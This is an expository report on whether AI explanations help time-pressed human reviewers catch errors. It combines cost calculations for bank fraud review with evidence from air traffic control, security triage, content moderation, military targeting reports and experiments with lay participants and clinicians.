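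The timing of shifts mattered as much as the size of the team. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the six analysts' hours evenly over the day instead of matching them to arrivals, expiry rose from 2% to 52%. A rule that raised the alert threshold as the queue grew kept expiry at 12% even with three analysts, because it sent them fewer payments.

Some organisations keep spare time for backlogs. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models a cybersecurity centre whose analysts spend 80% of each shift on alerts. Managers set a workload that nearly fills that 80%. If a backlog builds up, managers use the remaining 20%, some of their own time and on-call staff. A bank that fills its reviewers' spare time with reading would not have that time available for a backlog.

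### When does reading an explanation pay?

Reading is worthwhile if the errors it helps the reviewer catch are worth more than the time it takes and the new mistakes it causes:

p × g × L > c + (1 − p) × r × K

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, g is the added chance that the reviewer catches the error because he read the explanation, and L is the loss he avoids by catching it. On the other side, c is the loss from the time spent reading, r is the added chance that he rejects a correct output, and K is the loss from rejecting it.

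If a reviewer costs £30 an hour and reads for four seconds, c is about 3p. Suppose that reading raises his chance of catching an error by 10 percentage points and his chance of rejecting a correct output by one point, and that a missed error costs £100 and a wrong rejection £5.

If the system is wrong in one case out of 200, the expected gain from reading is 0.005 × 0.10 × £100 = £0.05 per case. The cost is £0.033 + 0.995 × 0.01 × £5, or about £0.08, so reading costs more than it gains. Wrong rejections account for more of that cost than wages do. If the system is wrong in one case out of five, the gain is £2.00 and the cost about £0.07, so reading is clearly worthwhile. With these figures, reading breaks even at an error rate of about 0.8%.

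A reviewer's time can be valued at their wage only while the team has time to spare. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), which deals with security alerts, points out that when analysts are scarce, each unnecessary escalation can delay a more serious investigation. Time spent reading explanations can cause the same delay.

Suppose the system that is wrong in one case out of five produces 15,000 alerts a day, and a reviewer without an explanation catches 40% of its errors. Each review is worth 0.20 × 0.40 × £100 = £8, and the ten reviewers can complete 14,400 of them a day at 15 seconds each, for a total of £115,200. Explanations raise the value of a review to £9.96, after subtracting the cost of wrong rejections, but lengthen it to 19 seconds. The reviewers can then complete only 11,368 reviews, worth about £113,200, so the bank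 is slightly worse off even though each review is better. With 12,000 alerts, the bank instead gains about £17,000 a day from the explanations, even though some 630 alerts go unreviewed.

The hardest quantity to estimate is g. The online retailer's experiment found no measurable gain, and if g is zero, no loss is large enough to justify the reading time. Reading time is also easy to underestimate, because a careful reviewer will want to check what he reads.

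*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built to investigate alerts and draft reports for analysts at a university's security operations centre. The analysts would not accept its written summaries of database lookups, even when these were correct, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. In more than four weeks, the analysts used the assistant for only three tickets, the centre's term for cases. The researchers then attached screenshots of the source pages, which analysts could check at a glance, and use began to rise. Over the last four weeks of the study, the assistant handled 48% of the centre's tickets. The researchers also changed its instructions and model along the way, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

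### Deadlines that events set

One can find out where a deadline comes from by asking what would happen if the reviewer took twice as long. An air traffic controller might let two aircraft come too close, while a content moderator might lose a bonus. An employer can give moderators more time by hiring people or lowering a target, but hiring more controllers doesn't give a controller more time once two aircraft are converging.

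Air traffic controllers use software called short-term conflict alert, which warns them when two aircraft are about to breach the minimum distance between them. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, requires that, where the situation permits, the warning leave enough time for every step from the controller noticing it to the aircraft completing its manoeuvre. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert*, measured these steps in 180 European incidents. On average, the alert came 26 seconds before the breach for aircraft en route and 20 seconds before it for aircraft approaching an airport. The controller gave the first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and the pilot began to respond about 10 seconds later.

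Subtracting these averages leaves the aircraft roughly six seconds to turn or climb when en route and none on approach. The calculation is crude, and the sample contains a higher share of serious incidents than normal traffic would. SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, says such systems give up to two minutes of warning. Even so, four seconds of reading could use up most of the margin in the most important cases.

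These alerts are often unnecessary. In its guidelines, EUROCONTROL tolerates up to 75% unnecessary alerts and prefers 50% or less, partly because earlier warnings bring more false ones. In a bank, an error rate like that would be a strong argument for reading explanations, but a controller who hesitates over a correct alert could fail to prevent a collision. Because controllers have no time to read an explanation of each alert, EUROCONTROL wants them to learn in training how the software detects conflicts and in which situations it works badly.

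In emergency calls, the time pressure comes partly from the emergency itself, such as a cardiac arrest, and partly from targets chosen by professional bodies. The US National Emergency Number Association (NENA) wants operators to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds, as its *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* announced. According to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, this time is measured only until the conversation can begin, so the target does not limit how long the operator may take to decide what help to send.

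NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, gives figures for that later stage from a study of 1.2 million records. Processing a call took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds in centres that followed the association's standard and almost 7 minutes in centres that followed none. The standard may not be the cause of the difference, since better-staffed centres may be more likely to adopt one. NFPA Journal also reports that few centres seem able to meet the target times and that there is no scientific evidence that these times are vital.

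Staffing still determines how long callers wait. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025) reports that the city's centre hired 48 people in one year and nine more early the next year. At that point it was answering about 83% of calls within 15 seconds, compared with about 95% in neighbouring Cobb County.

Pix's half-hour hold works like an event for the bank, which cannot extend it, although the regulator could.

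### Deadlines that organisations set

In security alert triage, analysts decide which warnings from a computer network deserve a full investigation. An attack under way can create a deadline, but the time allowed for each alert usually depends on how many there are. One analyst interviewed for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) said that the employer allowed only ten minutes per alert because there were so many. *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a single high-severity alert. At the university centre, the three analysts who used the AI assistant most took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions.

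Few security teams can spend ten minutes on every alert. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that, at ten minutes each, 4,500 alerts a day would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation had seven people handling 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. If all seven worked eight hours, they would have about two minutes per investigated alert, so many of these investigations must be quick looks or largely automatic. Companies sponsored both publications, and the one behind the survey sells AI for this work.

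*From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to measure an analyst's effort per alert, and that most industry figures are for elapsed time, which includes waiting. It estimates from experience that a low-severity alert takes 10 minutes of work, a medium one 30 and a high one 60. Documentation takes 30% of that time, which leaves 7 minutes for triage and analysis of a low-severity alert.

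Content moderators have far less time. Employers in India routinely gave moderators about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each, according to a study led by Tania Chatterjee and described in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). A TikTok moderator in Colombia interviewed for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds to view each. He worked seven hours a day, which allowed 28 seconds per video and left about 13 for the decision and everything else. Moderators who missed their targets could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary.

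Some reported figures are harder to reconcile. A moderator quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* described 700 to 1,000 cases per shift at 7 to 12 seconds each, but even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds would take less than three and a half hours.

TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association, explains that service agreements usually include these quotas as a target time, and that managers track how many cases exceed it. Quotas can also change decisions. Chatterjee watched moderators choose whatever took the fewest steps. On some platforms they were more likely to remove a problematic post, which took two steps, than to make it less visible, which took four. The pressure to meet the target would have weighed against any explanation that pointed to the slower option.

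The shortest reported time for a life-or-death decision comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system that, according to his sources, the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. In the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. UPI (2024) quotes an officer who gave the Guardian the same figure. Fortune (2024) adds that, according to the sources, the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune notes that the sources are unnamed and that it could not verify their claims.

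The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The IDF (2024) adds in a longer statement, updated in October 2026, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve any target an analyst identifies and that a commander decides whether to strike. Neither statement includes how long the examination takes, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation the military has not specifically addressed.

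If the reports are accurate, the pressure came mostly from the length of the list. According to Fortune's account of the sources, the checks were short partly because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* argues that generating targets quickly creates a need to authorise them quickly. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a mix of pressure for quantity, fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

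Ten officers working six hours a day could check 37,000 names in under four days if they spent 20 seconds on each. They would need more than three months if they spent ten minutes on each, the time one security team allowed for a network alert.

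## What do explanations do to people who must decide quickly?

An explanation is worth the seconds it takes to read only if it helps the reviewer catch errors. Most studies that try to measure this pay members of the public a few dollars to do short tasks online with help from a real or simulated AI system. These participants have no career at stake and no experience of the work, but researchers can enrol hundreds of them and know the right answer to every case.

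### Treating aliens against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test of time pressure. Participants acted as doctors for a series of sick aliens. They had to work out a medicine for each alien from its list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The best medicine scored 1 point, a second that fitted the rules less well scored 0.5, and any other scored nothing.

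The simulated AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, the second-best in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. Its explanation named the intermediate step, such as low blood pressure. One group saw the recommendation and explanation together with the case ("advice first"). Another had to answer alone, then saw both and could revise ("advice after"). A third group got a random mix of advice first, advice after and no advice, and a fourth had no help.

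To create time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues put two timers on the screen. One counted down the time left in the shift. The other allowed 60 seconds per alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. There was no penalty for running over. People in the advice-after group had a further 20 seconds to revise their answers.

In one experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, two of them with timers. When people saw the advice first, overreliance, the share of second-best and wrong recommendations they accepted, was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked a timed shift stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made the timed and untimed shifts harder to compare. If the same happens at work, analysts who hurry through most of the queue may also hurry through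 the few cases they have time for.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who worked a single 20-minute shift either with timers throughout or with none.

| Help | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
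| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Without timers, the three kinds of help gave similar results. With timers, giving the advice first was fastest, but people accepted 59% of the poor recommendations instead of 41%. Their average score hardly fell, because the AI gave poor recommendations in only 40% of cases and half of those still earned half a point. The extra overreliance therefore affected only about 7% of the aliens.

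Whether it is better to show advice first, which is faster, depends on how much harm an error does. An online retailer might prefer the faster design, but a hospital might not. At 41 seconds per alien, a person shown advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, score about 22 points and accept about seven poor recommendations. With advice shown after, the same person would treat about 22 aliens, score about 17 points and accept about four poor recommendations.

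Participants always saw the recommendation and the explanation together, so the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues do not show whether the recommendation alone would have had the same effect. Their explanation was also unusually easy to check, because participants could look up the named symptom in the rules on the screen.

### People stay close to where they start

One likely reason for the extra overreliance is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer on offer and adjust it too little. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe it as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. For a yes-or-no question, a person's odds on "yes" are

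odds = (data ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

The three ratios measure how strongly the facts of the case, the AI's output and the person's earlier expectations favour "yes" over "no". An ideal reasoner has exponents of 1, and an anchored one has a β above 1. In an invented example, the facts favour "no" by 3 to 1, the AI's "yes" should count 2 to 1 in favour of "yes", and the person had no expectations. An ideal reasoner's odds on "yes" are 1/3 × 2, or 0.67, so she answers "no". An anchored reasoner with a β of 2 has odds of 1/3 × 2², or 1.33, so she answers "yes" and repeats the AI's mistake.

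Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people anchor less on an AI's prediction when they have more time. They had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI prediction. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed eight correct predictions about students whom a trained participant should have been able to judge. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they rejected about 10% regardless of the time they had, although some of those predictions were also wrong. Extra time seems to have helped only where people knew enough to notice the error. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second.

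In a larger experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds for students about whom the AI was unsure and ten seconds for the other students. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including one that worked without the AI. The groups differed only when the AI was both unsure and wrong. People who were told that its confidence was low got 43.8% of these students right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI help. People working without the AI got 61.8% right, so a wrong prediction lowered accuracy considerably even when it came with a warning and extra time. The paper calls the confidence label an explanation, but "low confidence" gives no reason for the prediction, so the results are evidence about time and warnings rather than explanations of individual decisions.

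In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants do spatial puzzles and estimate counts, answering alone before they saw the AI's suggestion. Limiting the time for the initial answer had different effects in different tasks. But people with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. This seems to be the opposite of Rastogi's result, where more time made participants less likely to follow it.

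The order of the answers may explain the difference. Cao's participants started from their own answer and Rastogi's from the AI's, and in both experiments people who were short of time moved less from their starting answer. Time pressure may therefore make people more likely to keep whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with X-ray images, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice also agreed with it less often. The alien experiment fits this explanation only partly, because overreliance still rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.36 to 0.44, when the advice came after the person's initial answer. That experiment limited the time for both the initial answer and the revision, so its results can't show which limit mattered.

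### Crossing explanations with time limits

An experiment that measures what an explanation adds for someone in a hurry must compare people who see only the recommendation with people who also see reasons, in both timed and untimed cases. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, ran such an experiment with 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw advice that was right exactly half the time, and could then revise their answers.

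One group got the advice alone. Another also saw the words that LIME picked out as important. A third read a short justification by ChatGPT, which had been told the classifier's answer and asked to explain it, and could have defended the opposite answer just as readily. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. In the ordinary condition, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the timed condition, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

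Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong answer after good advice and how often they kept a right answer despite bad advice. In the ordinary condition, ChatGPT's justifications improved both. The time limit significantly lowered both measures, cancelling the improvement. It also lowered both with LIME, though less clearly. Averaged over all three payment rules, people who read ChatGPT's texts still had the highest final accuracy.

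Hurry seems more likely to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad than to have simply made them rely more on the AI. If they had simply relied on it more, they would have accepted more of its good advice too, but they accepted less. Haduong and Smith think that hurried people did rely more on the AI, and one participant described doing so.

Participants rushed more than the time limit required. They took about 30 seconds per review without a timer, which was within the limit on average, but only about 20 seconds with one. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their initial answer and 10% longer on the advice. Their accuracy barely changed, so the extra time did not help much on a task that most of them could not do.

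Greinecker (2025), in *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, a master's thesis, also tested explanations with and without a time limit, which applied to half of the decisions. 239 people looked at *Where's Waldo?* pictures, in which a man in a striped jumper hides in a crowd, along with an AI suggestion about whether he was there. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's confidence, a mock-up of LIME's highlighting, or both.

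The time limit led to fewer correct answers and more agreement with the AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in pathology, also found that average reliance on AI advice rose under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55. In Greinecker's study, the highlighting made people answer faster and agree with the AI more often, but it did not make them more accurate. Agreement rose mainly when the AI had correctly found Waldo and when it had wrongly reported that he was absent. Greinecker worries that a doctor could likewise accept an AI's wrong report that a patient has no tumour. Because the highlighting was only a mock-up, the result is about how coloured patches affect people searching a picture, and it provides little evidence about any real explanation method.

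### Do people read the explanation?

People may not read much of an explanation even when they have unlimited time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students without a time limit. For each student, they made their own prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature attributions as coloured highlighting in the table of student data, as a bar chart or as text.

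People took 1.9 times as long to make the final choice with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. But 44.8% of looks lasted less than five seconds. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their initial answer.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told people to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion, and 87% of them did not. The test was too poorly designed to prove that almost nobody read the explanations. The instruction was in the easiest of the 15 cases, and everyone who was shown it had already chosen the right answer and had just learned that the AI agreed, so they had no reason to read on. A few may have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong.

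The result suggests that people skip explanations of things they already believe. That would be a problem if an organisation relied on reviewers to notice when a system reaches a plausible answer for a discriminatory reason, because reviewers are least likely to read the explanation when they agree with the answer.

Quick decisions were not necessarily careless. People were right 75% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds, compared with 67% when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because they spent longer on students who were harder to judge. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterward, about the same as the AI alone.

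The explanations mattered more when the AI disagreed. People then switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while highlighting had no clear effect, even though all three displays contained the same kind of information. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text gave up a wrong answer 77% of the time and a right answer almost as often, at 73%. People with experience of AI did better, giving up a wrong answer 51% of the time and a right answer 37%.

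### More persuasive wording

Language models can write explanations that are much more fluent than a sentence listing the main attributions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this fluency helps. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

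The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were noticeably more willing to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanations reduced that difference, which may be why relying more on a fairly accurate system did not lead to more correct answers.

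Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, but it made people much slower. The recorded times understate the delay, because timing started immediately for a bare prediction but only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word. At the display's average speed, 100 words would have taken about six seconds to appear, a third of the time the bank with ten reviewers has for each alert.

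The experiment used explanations from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar. They do not expect people to react very differently to the newer explanations, but they did not repeat the experiment with them.

### When is reading worth the effort?

It would be easy to conclude that people are too lazy to use explanations. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. They can follow the AI, check its explanation or solve the task alone. The argument can be written as a comparison of three values:

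- following the AI: qB
- checking the explanation: rB − c
- solving the task alone: aB − s

B is what a correct answer is worth to the person, and q, r and a are the chances of getting one by each route. The effort of checking is c, and the effort of solving the task is s.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who either checks its answer or solves the task is right 95% of the time, and a correct answer is worth 60 seconds of effort. Following the AI is worth 48 seconds, and checking is worth 57 seconds minus the time it takes. The person will check only if it takes less than nine seconds and less time than solving the task. If other waiting cases make each second twice as valuable, the nine-second limit falls to 4.5 seconds.

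According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved people no effort, which left them no reason to check them. For example, reading a written explanation of a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion with a coloured line showing the route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The line did not reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and people got more answers right. Solving a maze of that size takes much longer than following the line to see whether it hits a wall.

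In the other studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" was harder to use than a line through the maze, because people had to trace the route themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers.

The maze is a favourable case because people can see from the walls when an explanation is wrong. The fraud analyst can't check his six red and green lines this way, because "new device" looks the same for an honest customer as for a thief. On this account, he has little reason to read them, however short they are.

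The value of a correct answer also depends on who benefits from it. A missed fraud that costs the bank £100 may cost the reviewer nothing, while falling behind his target may cost him a bonus. He can then have good reason to skip an explanation his employer wants him to read.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes unthinking acceptance harder by interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they consider the case for themselves. Checklists and compulsory pauses do this in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the approach with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

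In one experiment, a simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. Some people had to click a button to see them, others had to give their own answer first, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. These three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still accepted some when they would have done better alone.

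People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that asks its reviewers which screen they prefer may choose the one that helps them least. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) found that lay people's preferences among six styles of explanation also varied with the person and the situation. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing worked better for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the reviewers who most need it may benefit least.

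Besides being unpopular, forcing made people follow the AI less even when the AI was right, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. It also takes time that hurried reviewers do not have. With a compulsory 30-second wait, the bank's ten reviewers could finish at most 7,200 of their 12,000 daily alerts, even if they examined the data during the wait and decided the moment it ended.

Asking people for an initial answer takes less time, but in the alien experiment it still raised the time per case from 41 seconds to 55 when the timers were running. If it slowed the bank's reviewers by the same proportion, a 15-second review would take 20 seconds and the queue would grow without limit. Without timers, it added only three seconds, from 76 to 79. People with enough time probably worked through the puzzle even when they saw the advice first. Under pressure, they could skip that work unless they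 had to answer before seeing the advice.

This suggests delaying advice only for the people and cases that need it. Swaroop and colleagues took the people who had timers and a random mix of help, and compared the half who accepted more poor recommendations with the half who accepted fewer. On hard puzzles, the more reliant half scored 55% with advice first and 70% with advice after. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. The less reliant half gained little accuracy from the delay on either kind of puzzle.

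To use this finding, an organisation would have to know which reviewers rely too much on the system. Swaroop and colleagues could predict this from early behaviour, because people who accepted many poor recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Personality questionnaires predicted it much less well. An employer would need cases with known answers to measure over-reliance. The analysis was also done after the experiment and covered only about 45 people, so a system that adapts to a reviewer's over-reliance still needs its own test.

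Such a system might also change how people treat its advice. In the groups without timers, people who received advice first on only some cases accepted more of the poor recommendations than people who received it first on every case. Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference under time pressure, perhaps because hurried participants already relied heavily on the AI.

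## What happens when clinicians are shown explanations?

Explanations might be more useful to doctors and nurses than to the people who treated aliens or searched for Waldo, because clinicians have years of training, answer for their mistakes, and can examine the patient for information the software lacks. Researchers have studied clinicians using explanations in a simulated ward and online, asked them what they want, and followed radiologists through five years of ordinary work with an AI detector. Where experimenters recorded times, participants took from half a minute to several minutes per patient and were under no time pressure.

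### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive-care physicians make a round of six simulated patients in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each patient was a mannequin representing someone with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with a paper chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician examined the patient and chose the next hour's doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses an AI system recommended, and the physician could revise the prescription. Finally, the physician had to say whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

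The AI system was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations themselves. In 76 of the 228 trials the recommendation was unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. In the other 152 it was safe. The screen always showed four explanations with it:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
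- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three past patients who had influenced the recommendation most

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). In about seven more unsafe cases, they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. Counting those cases raises the 83% to 92%. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for help, so 83% against 29% is the fairer comparison.

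Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. The physicians' first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so one physician could reasonably reject a dose that another would have chosen. Stopping safe recommendations would still matter on a real ward, where unsafe advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped the same proportions of each kind, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones.

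To find out whether the explanations helped, the researchers had the 38 physicians wear eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a real increase of that size. The physicians also did not look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong with the unsafe advice.

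The physicians seem to have rejected most of the unsafe doses without studying the reasons given for them. One likely reason is that they had already committed to a dose, as people in the "advice after" group of the alien experiment had. A physician who has just prescribed a small dose of vasopressor can see that a very large one is suspicious without knowing how the system arrived at it. A moderately wrong dose would have been harder to catch this way, because it would have looked like ordinary disagreement between colleagues. An explanation might have been more useful there, but the experiment included no such cases. It also had no group that saw the recommendation alone, so it can't show how many unsafe doses the physicians would have rejected without explanations.

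A physician can refuse a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with the formula

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

which gives 0 for a physician who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it. Someone who prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence of 0.25. The measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were further from what physicians had chosen. Fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour compared with 80.

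The physicians who moved furthest towards unsafe doses tended to be those who then asked for help. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Part of the protection in this experiment therefore came from a colleague who was always available, whereas on a night shift the senior physician may be busy with another patient.

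Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings did not match where they had looked. They rated the panel showing three past patients only 1.4, yet it drew the most attention for its size, about six times as much as chance would predict. People may look at something for a long time because it puzzles them. A hospital that relies on a satisfaction survey could easily keep a panel that nobody uses or mistake a confusing panel for a popular one.

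The physicians were not rushed. The researchers had planned about seven minutes per patient, and the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data took 5.4 minutes on average. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation suite cannot reproduce the competing demands of a real unit. Although the physicians had time to think, had just formed their own opinions and were given grossly wrong advice, they let through about one in six unsafe recommendations, or one in 13 if every request for help would have caught the error.

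### Glaucoma referrals in half a minute

The 87 optometrists in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024) worked much faster. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often without symptoms, and optometrists have to decide which patients need a specialist soon. The participants saw test results for each of 20 real patients and chose between referral within three months, referral within three to twelve months, and no referral for now. A choice counted as correct if it matched whether and when the patient actually had surgery.

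Each optometrist judged five patients without help and then five in each of three other conditions, in random order. One condition showed the AI's recommendation alone. Another added the names of the three most important inputs, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres. The third added a scorecard, on which a patient started with 470 points and lost some for each risk factor, for example 470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342. Any score below 395 meant an urgent referral. The scorecard was the model itself, so it showed exactly how the AI reached its recommendation, whereas the researchers selected the three inputs by applying SHAP to a neural network. In every condition the AI was right about four patients and wrong about one.

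| Help | Correct referrals | Median time per patient | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 35 s | – |
| AI recommendation alone | 58% | 28 s | 77% |
| With three main inputs | 60% | 33 s | 92% |
| With scorecard | 62% | 33 s | 85% |

Help from the AI improved accuracy, but the differences between the three kinds of help could be due to chance. The optometrists decided seven seconds faster with the bare recommendation than without help, but only two seconds faster when it came with an explanation. Practice may account for part of the saving, because everyone did the unaided cases first. The three inputs also made people significantly more likely to accept wrong advice. Each of the 87 optometrists saw one wrong recommendation per condition. About 67 followed it when it came alone, and about 80 did when it came with the three inputs. About 74 (85%) followed it with the scorecard,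 which was not clearly different from either.

The agreement rates show that the optometrists could hardly tell good advice from bad. Without explanations, they followed 72% of all recommendations and 77% of the wrong ones, so they must have followed only about 71% of the right ones. With explanations, the rate for right advice rose to between 74% and 78%, still below the rate for wrong advice. The wrong recommendations concerned patients whom both of the researchers' models had misjudged, and whose test results probably misled people too. Explanations seem to have made the optometrists more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. In the calculation for the bank's reviewers, g was the amount by which an explanation raised the chance of catching an error. Here, with the three inputs, g was negative, so no saving in reading time could have made the explanations worthwhile as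 a check on errors.

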